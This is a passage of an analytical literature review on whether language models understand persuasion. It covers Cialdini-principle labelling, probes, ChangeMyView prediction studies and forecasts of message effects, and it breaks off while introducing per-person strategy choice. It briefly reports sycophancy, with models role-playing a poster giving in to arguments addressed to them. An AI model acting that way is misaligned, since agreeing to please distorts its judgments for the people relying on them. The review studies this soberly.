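Researchers suspected that models lack persuasion theory before PersuasiveToM. *Evaluating Intention Detection Capability of Large Language Models in Persuasive Dialogues* (Sakurai and Miyao, 2024) introduced a test of whether models detect intentions in persuasive conversations. They designed it to allow analysis by type of intention, which is useful because a good average can hide very poor performance on one type. Yu and colleagues describe their benchmark, PersuasiveToM, as similar but more comprehensive.

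*InterIntent* (2024) found a related weakness in a social deduction game, where players work out who is secretly on which side. Models were 88% accurate at selecting intentions but trailed people by 20% at inferring the intentions of others. This supports the premise that models of that period misread people. It also makes a lack of persuasion theory seem less necessary as an explanation, because a model that is generally poor at inferring intentions will do badly on sales talk whether or not it has such a theory.

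It is harder to say how badly models misread persuaders, because PersuasiveToM's official answers are open to dispute. People don't fully agree about intentions. In *PerSo*, Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026) showed three computer science students a target's own reply and asked them to pick out the target's belief, emotion and intent from multiple-choice options. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of students was 0.91 for belief but 0.71 for intent. That is good agreement, but these targets had just written down their reactions. Persuaders often have a reason to hide their intentions, so readers would probably disagree more about them.

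The premise is probably true of the models Yu and colleagues tested, since three students did much better on the same questions. It is unclear how large the problem is or whether current models still have it.

### Does reading an intention take theory?

People can evidently recognize many intentions without studying persuasion theory. Most customers who hear "only two left" know that the salesperson wants to hurry them, though very few have read Cialdini. The students who answered PersuasiveToM's questions were computer scientists, yet they matched most of the official answers.

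Shoppers arguably have a rough theory of persuasion, which is more or less what Friestad and Wright meant by persuasion knowledge. If that counts as a theory, the claim that models lack one becomes much bolder, because it means they lack what an ordinary shopper knows. One could test this by asking a model in everyday language what the salesperson is trying to do. PersuasiveToM instead asks it to choose among six phrases condensed from Cialdini's principles.

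Choosing among those phrases does take some theory, or at least some knowledge of how Yu and colleagues divide it up. They wrote fuller definitions of the six principles, but the model prompts they print contain only the dialogue, the question and the choices. The definitions would have settled some hard cases. Under them, citing research findings counts as authority, which a reader might not guess from the answer option about demonstrating expertise, and urgency counts as scarcity.

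In other cases the definitions make the choice harder. When David suggests that Emily try planning for one day, he is asking for a small first step, which fits commitment. But the definition of reciprocity gives free trials as an example, so a reader who had studied it might hesitate. Both labels are defensible, but the benchmark accepts only one, so a model could know Cialdini's principles well and still lose marks because it doesn't know how this benchmark distinguishes them.

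### Stating a concept and using it

Models can probably state persuasion theory, though the closest evidence comes from other subjects. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. Cialdini's principles of persuasion weren't on the list, but it would be odd if a model that can define Pareto optimality couldn't define scarcity, which many marketing websites explain.

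When a person can define a haiku, we assume they can also recognise one. This assumption is usually right because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and misjudge examples in the same way. Exams rely on this predictability. A few questions can show that a person understands a concept if nobody who misunderstood it would get them all right. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone.

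Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, so a model could answer the keystone questions correctly and still fail to apply the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then seemed to recognise that its lines didn't rhyme.

To measure how common this is, they took the concepts that a model had defined correctly and asked it to judge whether examples were genuine, produce new examples and edit existing ones. They report a failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The 0.55 is twice the actual error rate, because guessing would be right half the time in the judging task and they scaled the result so that 1 means guessing. The models were wrong about 27% of the time, which is high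 for concepts already defined correctly but still much better than guessing.

The bias questions come closest to labelling persuasion. Mancoridis and colleagues collected 40 texts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and behavioural scientists labelled the biases in them. Experts can disagree about whether an angry post shows a particular bias, so some of the models' errors may be differences of opinion. People might also fail these questions. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to this worry with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but a human score on the same questions would be more convincing.

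They also had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, while o3-mini, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time. Reasoning didn't help on every task, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing examples. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

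The finding still weakens the inference that models with low scores lack persuasion theory. If a marketing student can't spot reciprocity in a sales pitch, the lecturer may reasonably conclude that the student hasn't learned what reciprocity is. That conclusion is less safe for a language model, which can have learned the definition and still fail to apply it.

Something similar may happen when models do the persuading. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which some models tried to change the stance of others. Before each post, the persuader wrote a plan. The researchers had GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, label Cialdini's principles in both the plan and the post. Only 72.7% of the principles in the plans also appeared in the posts. The consensus principle appeared in 84.8% of the plans but 49.6% of the posts.

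This looks like a gap between knowing that a persuader should mention what other people do and actually mentioning it, but there are other possible explanations. A short post may not have room for everything in the plan. Some of the plan labels may also be wrong, because the researchers had people check GPT-5-mini's labels on the posts but not on the plans.

### Approving a label and choosing one

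That human check is the best direct evidence that a model can apply Cialdini's principles. Two annotators each read 50 posts. For every post, they saw whether GPT-5-mini had marked each of the six principles as present or absent, along with a definition and an example of the principle, and judged whether the model was right. Across 600 judgements, they approved 87.3% of the model's decisions, ranging from 81% for liking to 91% for consensus.

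The annotators approved 86.2% of GPT-5-mini's "present" decisions and 88.2% of its "absent" ones, so the high rate didn't come from marking everything absent. The model could hardly have done this well with no working knowledge of the principles.

But it is easier to approve a label than to choose one. Suppose a model labels "your neighbour bought one" as an appeal to liking. An annotator who reads that people are influenced by those they find relatable may think a neighbour is relatable enough and approve the label. Without seeing the model's label, the same annotator would probably have chosen "consensus". So the check measures how often a label is defensible, which can be much higher than how often the model and a person would independently choose the same one.

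GPT-5-mini's 87.3% accuracy is also measured per principle. If its errors fell at random, it would get all six principles right in about 44% of the posts (0.873^6).

*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) reports two checks on a language model's labels for persuaders' turns in conversations about donating to charity. The model used a scheme of 41 labels. An expert reviewed 100 of the labelled turns and confirmed 84, and most of the rest were borderline cases between neighbouring strategies. The researchers also compared the model's labels with those people had independently given to 300 of the dialogues. Because the human annotators had used a different scheme, the researchers reduced both schemes to three broad groups: persuasive appeals, persuasive questions and everything else. Even then, Cohen's kappa was only 0.507.

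Some of that disagreement probably comes from forcing two schemes into the same three groups. Still, three broad groups should be much easier to agree on than 41 labels, and agreement was weaker than the expert's 84% would suggest. When three models labelled the turns, all three chose the same strategy in only 34.1% of cases.

Persuasive tactics seem harder to label than their effects. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to label debates between people and language models. Members of the research team reviewed the labels and put the model's accuracy at 90.2% on whether a turn showed a change of stance, but at 73.3% on which persuasive strategy a message used.

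### Tactics in parliament and on Telegram

Models did much worse on texts that trained people had labelled. Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) collected parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish, and posts in Russian from the messaging service Telegram, for *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages*. Two native speakers annotated each document, and a third person checked the result against the guidelines. The annotation scheme has 25 techniques in six broad groups, such as distraction and attacks on reputation.

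They asked five models to find the broad groups in each sentence, without giving them any examples, and scored the answers with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of the model's labels that are correct, and R is recall, the share of the correct labels that the model found. F1 is high only when both are high, and a model that labels everything will have high recall but low precision. The models' F1 scores, pooled over all the labels, were between 0.25 and 0.40 out of a possible 1.

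The models did best on tactics that show in the wording. When Piskorski and colleagues asked about one group of tactics at a time, the highest score was 0.56 for attacks on reputation and 0.50 for manipulative wording. For distraction, no model scored above 0.28. Piskorski and colleagues point out that a reader has to keep the wider discussion in mind to notice that a speaker has changed the subject. A sentence-by-sentence test makes this very hard, whatever the model knows about persuasion.

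These scores aren't directly comparable with the 87.3% for Cialdini's principles, because the scheme comes from research on propaganda and bad arguments and groups techniques differently. For instance, it treats appeals to authority and popularity as ways of justifying a claim, and time pressure as a call to action. The five models were also small or ageing: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

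Training on the corpus's own labels did not solve the problem either. Piskorski and colleagues trained a smaller language model for each language to recognise the 25 individual techniques, and the average F1 was 0.24 for Bulgarian, 0.23 for Polish and 0.07 for Russian, which had the least training data. Some techniques had too few examples to learn from. But if models trained on thousands of labelled sentences still do badly, a low score for a model trained on none is poor evidence that it lacks persuasion theory.

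These results suggest that models can apply persuasion theory reasonably well when they consider one principle at a time and the tactic is evident in the text. They are less reliable when they have to match a particular scheme. None of the studies compared a current model's Cialdini labels with labels that experts chose independently.

### Looking inside the model

A model might register a tactic internally even when it can't name it. Researchers look for such traces with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that they train on a model's internal activity. As a language model reads a conversation, each of its layers turns every word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe takes one of these lists, h, and calculates

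p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a table of weights that sets how much each number counts towards each possible answer, and b is a constant added to each answer's score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. During training, researchers adjust W and b but leave the language model unchanged.

The probe only computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, so it can't do any complicated processing. If it can separate emotional appeals from logical ones in conversations it wasn't trained on, the activations must already contain something that distinguishes them. But the model may not use this information when it answers a question.

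Jaipersaud and colleagues trained a probe for persuasive strategy on Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They used GPT-4o to write the training conversations, roughly a hundred each for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. Then they ran the probe on the human conversations in PersuasionForGood. In one conversation they examined closely, the probe gave its highest probabilities for credibility at three turns where the persuader did appeal to credibility. It also gave fairly high probabilities early in the conversation, where there were no clear appeals of that kind.

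They had trouble scoring the probe on the whole collection because they had no labels they trusted. As a check, they compared a model's labels with a human annotator's and got a kappa of 0.33. If the three kinds of appeal were equally common, that would mean the two agreed on only about 55% of the lines. They call the model GPT-4, but this seems to be their abbreviation for GPT-4.1-Nano, a very small OpenAI model. They attribute the low agreement to how subjective the task is, and cite other work that found the same. GPT-4.1-Nano could also be bad at the task. Comparing one model with one person can't show which explanation is right, but having a second person label the same lines would help a lot.

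Jaipersaud and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano's answers as the reference. For each turn, they averaged the probabilities for the three appeals and measured how far the probe's average was from the reference. On most turns, the probe came closer to the reference than Llama did when they asked it which strategy the persuader was using.

This is weak evidence that a small model holds more information about persuasive strategy than it gives when asked, which would count against the claim that it doesn't encode the theory. Matching averages doesn't show that two labellers agree, since each could find credibility appeals in half the lines without ever picking the same line. GPT-4.1-Nano also seems to have labelled opening greetings as emotional appeals, so a probe that matched it there would be reproducing a mistake.

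The comparison also somewhat favored the probe, which was trained on about a hundred examples of each appeal, while Llama was given none. Some of the probe's advantage may therefore come from learning how the categories work.

The probe also doesn't show whether models encode Cialdini's principles. Its categories come from Aristotle, and a model could separate logic from emotion without encoding reciprocity. To find out, researchers would have to train a probe for each principle and test it line by line against human labels.

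### Training on people's preferences

Yu and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback biases models towards "benefits". If they are right, a model could know persuasion theory and still give the wrong answer, so a lack of theory isn't the only possible explanation for the errors.

Yu and colleagues' explanation is only a hypothesis, and the mechanism is unclear. Preference training shapes how a model talks to its user, but their explanation requires it to also shape how the model describes other people's motives. Training a model to be polite doesn't necessarily make it worse at noticing when others are rude.

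Politeness, the explanation stressed in the paper's main text, doesn't explain why the wrong answers went to "benefits", because another option, about praising people and finding things in common, sounds at least as polite. The explanation in the appendix, that the training highlights benefits for humans, fits better, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the "benefits" option's loose wording.

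The labels from *Belief Cascades* are slight evidence against a general bias toward reciprocity. GPT-5-mini is also a chat model and presumably had similar training, but it applied the reciprocity label to only 16.5% of the persuaders' posts. It could give each post several labels, so it never had to choose reciprocity as the closest match for a plain reason. However, the posts were about public policy and may have contained few favours or concessions.

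The hypothesis would be fairly easy to test. Meta, Google and Alibaba publish some of their models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Researchers could ask both versions the same questions and count how often each wrongly chooses "benefits". If preference training causes the bias, the earlier version should show much less of it. Assistants also go through other kinds of training, so the cleanest comparison would use a copy of the model saved just before the preference stage. The researchers should also try replacing "benefits" with "favours that call for a return", because if the bias then disappears, the wording probably caused it.

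### An experiment that would decide

A test of whether models lack persuasion theory would start with experts in the theory labeling lines from real conversations. They would do this before any model did, so that a model's labels couldn't influence theirs. For *Mind What You Ask For* (2025), four researchers with expertise in psychology, sociology and AI did something close to this when they assigned Cialdini's principles to arguments that language models had written.

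They could assign more than one principle to an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) uses a similar rule for logic, emotion and credibility, because one reply can cite statistics and also tell a personal story. The form should also have a box for plain reasons, such as "this machine extracts twelve litres a day".

The experts will still disagree, and it would be a mistake to throw out every line they disagree on. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), five annotators labelled each text for techniques of social influence. Requiring three of the five to agree excluded 71 of the 871 texts, while requiring only two to agree excluded 2 texts. The lines excluded this way are likely to be the subtle ones, where a difference between people and models would be most interesting. It would be better to keep them and compare each model's agreement with the experts to the experts'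 agreement with one another.

Current models would first define the six principles from memory. They would then label the lines under three conditions: with only the names of the principles, with full definitions, and with definitions plus worked examples. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* already varies the number of examples given to one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, from 0 to 30. People with no training in persuasion should do the same tasks, to show how much of the work requires knowing the theory.

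The models should also say in their own words what each persuader wants the target to think or feel. Experts would grade these answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. This part matters most for the claim about intentions, because success doesn't depend on whether a model knows the labels.

If the models define the principles badly and improve a great deal once they have the definitions, Yu and colleagues are right that theory was missing. If the models define the principles well and improve only with worked examples, they had the theory but needed to learn how the experts apply it. If they label the lines badly in every condition but describe the persuaders' aims as well as the experts do, they can read persuaders and have trouble only with the categories. If their descriptions are also poor, and definitions don't improve them, the models have trouble reading people,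 and teaching them more Cialdini probably won't help.

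## Predicting what will change a person's mind

The Reddit forum ChangeMyView allows a fairer test of prediction than PersuasiveToM's scripted dialogues because it contains real attempts at persuasion, including many that failed. People post a view, give their reasons and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ).

The target awards the delta, and can judge better than anyone else whether a reply changed their mind. Nobody scripted the target's side of the conversation to suit the persuader, and researchers can usually compare the successful reply with one that failed to change the same person's mind about the same view.

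A missing delta is weaker evidence than an awarded one, because the poster may not have read the reply, may already have been persuaded by a similar one, or may change their mind later in the exchange. Posters also give the same delta for a small concession as for a complete reversal. The people who post on the forum have asked for counterarguments, unlike most people whom others try to persuade.

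### One reply at a time

For *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Lin Chen, Yitong Chen and Yong Li took 2,262 posts from a ChangeMyView archive that other researchers published in 2016. They kept only replies that earned a delta without further discussion, and paired each with a random failed reply to the same post, for a total of 3,016 pairs. They then showed eight models one reply at a time and told them to play the poster and say whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

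The models' answers matched the posters' only slightly more often than chance would predict. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, and the models were wrong on 41% to 46% of the replies.

These two sets of figures are really the same result. Half of the replies had earned a delta, so if a model says "yes" to a share q of them, the agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5

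whatever q is. Kappa is then (pₒ − 0.5) / 0.5, or 2pₒ − 1. GPT-5.5 was right 58.9% of the time, which gives 2 × 0.589 − 1 = 0.178.

Because half the replies were successful, kappa also equals the share of successful replies that the model accepted minus the share of failed ones that it accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, accepted about 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the failed ones, for a kappa of about 0.09. GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, accepted 38% and 27%, for a kappa of about 0.11. The two were about equally bad at telling which replies had worked, even though Gemini accepted most replies and GLM-4.7 rejected most.

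The errors were partly systematic. Seven of the eight models gave mostly the same answers when Chen, Chen and Li repeated the test. The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.55. So they seem to apply a similar standard of persuasiveness, which differs from what persuaded these people.

### Cues that models misjudge

To find out how the posters' decisions differed from the models', Chen, Chen and Li measured features of the posts and replies and calculated how each feature was related to both sets of decisions. The table gives odds ratios, which are above 1 for features associated with persuasion and below 1 for features associated with failure.

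| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other sites | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words that the post didn't use | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definite words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (no reliable effect) |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (no reliable effect) | 0.90 |

The models were right about length, the strongest cue, and about links. But they tended to reject replies that brought in new material, even though these persuaded posters more often. New material may work better because someone who has thought about a view has probably already considered the points closest to it. The measure of newness is crude, though. It counts the words that the post and reply share, so a reply that makes an old point in different words would count as new.

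They also report that models were much less willing than people to change their minds about a long post, and more willing when the post often used "I" and "my". The pairing makes these comparisons unreliable. Every post supplied as many successes as failures, so we can't tell from the human data whether people who write long or personal posts are harder or easier to persuade, while the models' answers didn't have to be evenly split for each post.

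GPT-5.1 labelled each reply for appeals to logic, emotion and credibility. By design, half of all the replies in the sample had earned a delta. Of the replies that relied on emotion alone, only 41.7% had earned one, and the models on average accepted even fewer, 24.3%. Because the sample was balanced in this way, these figures don't measure how often emotional appeals succeed on the forum.

That comparison is based on little data. Emotion-only replies make up 1.0% of the 6,032, or about 60, so the posters' figure of 41.7% represents about 25 replies and could easily be off by twelve points either way. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since two people who labelled a sample of 100 replies agreed with a kappa of only 0.66.

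The evidence that the models overestimate credibility is stronger. Of about 900 replies that combined logic, emotion and credibility, 57.1% had succeeded and the models accepted 65.9%. The comparison still doesn't hold length constant, and a reply that makes all three kinds of appeal is likely to be long.

### Playing the poster and watching the poster

Playing the poster doesn't quite test whether a model can predict somebody else's reaction, as a persuader must. Chen, Chen and Li therefore repeated the test with the models as outside observers, who had to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's mind. All eight models predicted a change of mind less often as observers than they had as the poster.

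Gemini changed the most. It accepted about 80% of all replies as the poster and about 20% as an observer. As an observer, it accepted 24% of the successful replies and 17% of the failed ones, so it was no better at telling them apart than before. A developer who used this model to test a sales line could make the line look persuasive or unpersuasive by changing a few words of the instructions.

Chen, Chen and Li suggest that the role-play brings out sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the person talking to them. When a model plays the poster, the challenger's argument is addressed to it, so giving in is a way of agreeing. This fits the results, but a model acting as an observer also has a good reason to answer "no", because most attempts to change someone's mind on the internet probably fail, and nobody told the models that half had succeeded in this sample.

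People usually err in the other direction. They think persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, according to research on the third-person effect.

### Two replies side by side

In PerSo, Zamani and colleagues gave models an easier question about the same forum. They showed each model a post and two replies, one of which had earned a delta, and asked it to rate each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 4, with no ties. They counted the higher-rated reply as the model's choice.

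The test used 200 threads from 2024 and 2025. Qwen-3.5-397B, an open Chinese model, did best, picking the successful reply 76% of the time. Three computer science students averaged 60%, and the best of them scored 75%.

| Percentage correct | Successful reply | Poster's belief | Poster's emotion | Poster's intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Always choosing the longer reply | 65.5 | – | – | – |
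| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.0 | 79.5 | 37.3 | 77.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 83.0 | 59.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen-3.5-397B | 76.0 | 80.5 | 41.0 | 75.0 |
| Average of three students | 60.0 | 70.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 |
| Best of three students | 75.0 | 85.0 | 65.0 | 85.0 |

The students' scores are a weak standard for this task because each student judged only 20 pairs. The best got 15 right and the worst got 8. If all three could pick the winner 60% of the time, the best of them would still get at least 15 right by luck in about a third of such tests. So we can't tell whether the best model is better than people at choosing between replies, or better than the most perceptive people.

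### How far length gets

Successful replies in PerSo averaged 242 words and failed ones 155. Always choosing the longer reply would have scored 65.5%, higher than four of the fifteen models and settings that Zamani and colleagues tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also trained four simple classifiers on surface features such as length, readability and variety of vocabulary. These scored between 62.5% and 68.0%, so the best was only 2.5 percentage points above length alone.

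Qwen's 76% is therefore 26 points better than guessing but only about ten points better than counting words. Length may also be a reasonable cue, since a longer reply has room for more evidence and more answers to objections, and may show the poster that the writer made an effort. But a model that relies on length doesn't need to know anything about the particular poster.

Zamani and colleagues checked whether length explained the results by removing the 33 pairs in which the successful reply was more than 4.97 times as long as the other. Qwen's score fell to 71.3% on the remaining 167 pairs. They conclude that length had a limited effect.

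This check leaves in many pairs where one reply is two or three times as long as the other. It is still informative, because we can calculate the word-counting program's score on the remaining pairs. The program was right on 131 of the 200 pairs, including all 33 that the check removed, so it would get 98 of the other 167 right, or 58.7%. Qwen beats that by more than twelve points, so it must be using something besides length.

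By the same arithmetic, Qwen got all 33 of the removed pairs right. It may have chosen the successful replies for good reasons, or simply because they were much longer. Each model's score on the 69 pairs in which the successful reply was not the longer one would help settle this.

### Forecasting the poster's reaction

Zamani and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to test whether models could predict what the poster would believe, feel and intend after reading a reply. The models received the post and the reply, but not the poster's response to that reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to the response, had written the correct option and three wrong ones for each question.

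In one thread, a persuader argued from medical progress. The poster accepted that medicine needed to advance further, but was still worried about well-being more broadly. The correct forecast would be that the poster had partly changed their belief, felt receptive and wanted to qualify the original claim. "Intent" here means what the target plans to do next, whereas the question that models did so poorly on in PersuasiveToM was about the persuader's intention.

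Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, was the best model on all three, with 83.0% on belief, 80.5% on intent and 59.0% on emotion. The best student did slightly better on each. Emotion was by far the hardest for models, and two of the smaller ones did no better than guessing.

The task is difficult partly because people disagree about the right answers. When the students later read the poster's actual reply, any two of them agreed on the emotion it expressed only 70% to 75% of the time. A model predicting that emotion can't be expected to do much better, so 59% is quite good.

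The intent scores are probably too high, because the wording of the options helps identify the correct one. In 49.2% of the intent questions, the correct option was the one least similar to the conversation. A program that always chose the least similar option would therefore have got nearly half of them right without understanding anything about the poster. Zamani and colleagues tested a program that always chose the most similar option. It scored 11.8%, which they take as a sign that similarity doesn't reveal the answer. But guessing would score 25%, and a score so far below that shows that similarity and correctness are related. The cause seems to be that Gemini was instructed to keep the correct answers abstract, while its wrong answers stayed close to what people had said.

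A model can be good at forecasting a person's reaction but worse at picking the winning reply. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was as good as Qwen on intent and nearly as good on belief, but fourteen points worse at choosing between replies. Asking Qwen to reason first raised its score on emotion from 41.0% to 48.8% but lowered its score on choosing between replies from 76% to 73%. If a model chose between replies by first predicting how the poster would react to each, the two abilities would probably rise and fall together more than this.

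### Why the two studies disagree

The best model was right 58.9% of the time in the first study and 76% in the second, although both used ChangeMyView. The studies differed mainly in the form of the question and the choice of replies.

A model that judges a reply alone has to decide how persuasive is persuasive enough, and that depends on how stubborn the poster is. A model that compares two replies to the same poster doesn't, because the poster's stubbornness affects both. Comparison is also easier for a purely statistical reason. Suppose that a model scores each reply for persuasiveness, that the scores of successful and failed replies form two bell curves of equal width, and that their centres are d standard deviations apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, the best possible accuracy is

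one reply at a time: Φ(d / 2)

two replies side by side: Φ(d / √2)

GPT-5.5's 58.9% accuracy on single replies corresponds to a d of about 0.45, which would give 62% on pairs. So a model no better than GPT-5.5 at telling which replies persuade should be at least three points more accurate on pairs than on single replies. The gain should be somewhat larger if the scores it gives replies also vary from post to post for reasons unrelated to the replies.

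*A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection* (Hoang, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this. It used the same 2016 archive but asked models to choose between two replies. LLaMA3-70B, a much older model than GPT-5.5, was right 64.9% of the time. Two other models scored 61.7% and 56.9%, and a program that used only word frequencies scored 56.5%. The pairs should have been fairly hard, because the study matched replies with similar wording.

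The rest of the gap probably comes from newer models and from how Zamani and colleagues chose their threads. They required the poster to have answered both replies at some length, which excludes failed replies that the poster never read. They also required the successful reply to have more upvotes, which any Reddit user can give to show approval, than the failed one. The median was 14 upvotes for successful replies and 2 for failed ones.

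The upvote rule makes the test much less personal. It keeps threads in which the poster and other users preferred the same reply, so a model can do well by knowing what Reddit users like. A persuader would most need to understand the individual in the threads the rule removes, where a reply persuaded the poster but didn't appeal to anyone else.

Hoang and colleagues also report a more surprising result. They had models rate each reply on eight qualities, such as how interesting, shareable and truthful it seemed, and trained a classifier to predict success mainly from these ratings. With ratings from Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the classifier was right about 82% of the time, while Gemma2 itself was right only 56.9% of the time when asked directly. This could mean that the model detects the relevant qualities but weighs them badly, though it would be wise to see the result repeated before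 concluding this. Hoang and colleagues don't describe shuffling the order of the two replies before the rating. If the successful reply always came first, the classifier could have identified it from any consistent difference in how the model rated first and second replies.

### Convincing to whom?

Models are better at predicting what most people will find convincing than at predicting what will change one person's mind. *Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-4o with a simple program on both tasks. The program measures 55 surface features of a text, such as numbers, links, hedges and emotional words, and learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each.

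When asked which of two arguments was more convincing, GPT-4o agreed with a crowd's judgment 85.5% of the time and the program agreed 77.5% of the time. The program did better on ChangeMyView, where the poster decides whether a reply changed their mind. It judged 58.5% of replies correctly, while GPT-4o judged 52.8% correctly, barely better than a coin toss.

The ChangeMyView comparison was unfair to GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues showed it only the reply and asked whether the text was persuasive, without telling it what view the reply was supposed to change. The program didn't get the post either, but it had learned from thousands of replies which kinds tend to earn a delta. The result is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-4o can predict a person's reaction. The program scored almost the same as GPT-5.5, which achieved 58.9% on a similar sample after reading the poster's whole argument.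 Either the poster's argument helped GPT-5.5 little, or that help was roughly offset because GPT-5.5 hadn't learned which replies usually win.

Gong and colleagues also used data from an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which people rated their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument. About a third of them moved more than one point towards the argument. GPT-4o called nearly every argument persuasive, so it was right only 32.8% of the time. The question "Is this persuasive?" is ambiguous, and GPT-4o seems to have judged whether the arguments were good rather than whether they would change a reader's mind.

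### Forecasting experiments

Predicting how one person will react to one message is very hard, because so much depends on things the message doesn't show. The average effect across many people is easier to predict. A shop might know that "only two left" raises sales by a few per cent without knowing whether it will work on the next customer.

Researchers measure a message's average effect by showing it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who saw something else. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants (*Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, 2026). They asked GPT-4 to answer as various Americans would after seeing each version of the material, then compared its simulated answers across versions. Not all of the experiments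 were about persuasion, but a persuader choosing a message for a large audience also has to predict average effects.

GPT-4's forecasts were strongly correlated with the real effects, and about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. It did well even on studies that were still unpublished when its training data ended, so it can't simply have remembered the results. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, which tested many interventions at once, the correlation was lower but still comparable to that of experts' pooled forecasts.

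However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects, which a correlation doesn't reveal. Suppose three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9. The correlation is a perfect 1, but predicting no effect would have been more accurate for every message.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, made this comparison with the real data. They looked at the 156 effects that the original researchers had predicted in advance, where GPT-4's correlation was 0.81. To measure how much GPT-4 improved on a forecast of no effect, they used

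skill = 1 − (GPT-4's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always predicting zero)

GPT-4's skill was only 0.10, but shrinking its forecasts by a factor estimated from the other studies raised it to 0.66. So GPT-4 was fairly good at predicting which messages work better than others but very poor at predicting how large their effects are.

Shao and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4's forecast matched the human result. They counted a match when the data ruled out a difference of more than 0.20 standard deviations between the two. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects. Always predicting zero would have matched 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. That leaves 16 effects that GPT-4 matched and a forecast of zero did not. A model that couldn't predict how people respond would be expected to get one or two such matches by luck, so GPT-4's ability is real, but it shows in far fewer cases than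 the 58 matches suggest.

Models newer than GPT-4 don't necessarily overestimate a message's effect. Shao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 two published experiments that used the consensus principle. In one, researchers told Americans that 79% of their compatriots think people should try to fight global warming. Sonnet simulated each participant from that person's earlier answers, with and without the message. The experiment had four measures of people's intentions, such as whether they meant to discuss climate change. Sonnet matched the human effect on three of them, but a forecast of zero would have matched those three too.

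Sonnet did much worse at predicting changes in what people believed about others. The message raised real participants' estimates of how many people support climate action, and related beliefs, by 0.351 standard deviations, while Sonnet's simulated participants moved by only 0.065. A consensus message is supposed to work by changing these beliefs, so Sonnet got this step badly wrong even where its forecast of the outcome was acceptable. Shao and colleagues chose to emphasise this measure after seeing the results, which makes it weaker evidence than their planned tests. The instructions may have contributed to the error, since they included a record of each simulated person's earlier beliefs, and Sonnet may have kept too closely to it.

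Simulated answers can look realistic and still give the wrong effect. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Zonghan Li, 2026) tested three models on an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. How closely the simulated answers resembled real ones was only weakly related to how accurately the models estimated the interventions' effects, and choosing the most realistic model or prompt sometimes made the estimates worse. The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes, apparently because the models predicted that people who changed their opinion would also change their behaviour.

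This matters for attempts to improve the forecasts by training. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million individual answers from 210 past experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*), and the models' simulated answers became more accurate even for studies outside the training data. More accurate answers may not mean better predictions of which message will change people's minds, so one would have to test those predictions against the effects themselves.

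## Choosing a strategy for a particular person

To choose the best line for a customer, a salesperson has to compare several lines, most of which nobody will ever say. The salesperson could tell this customer "only two left", or "your neighbour bought one", or that the machine is quieter than a fridge. For a target x, the best strategy is

s*(x) = the strategy s with the highest P(success | s, x)

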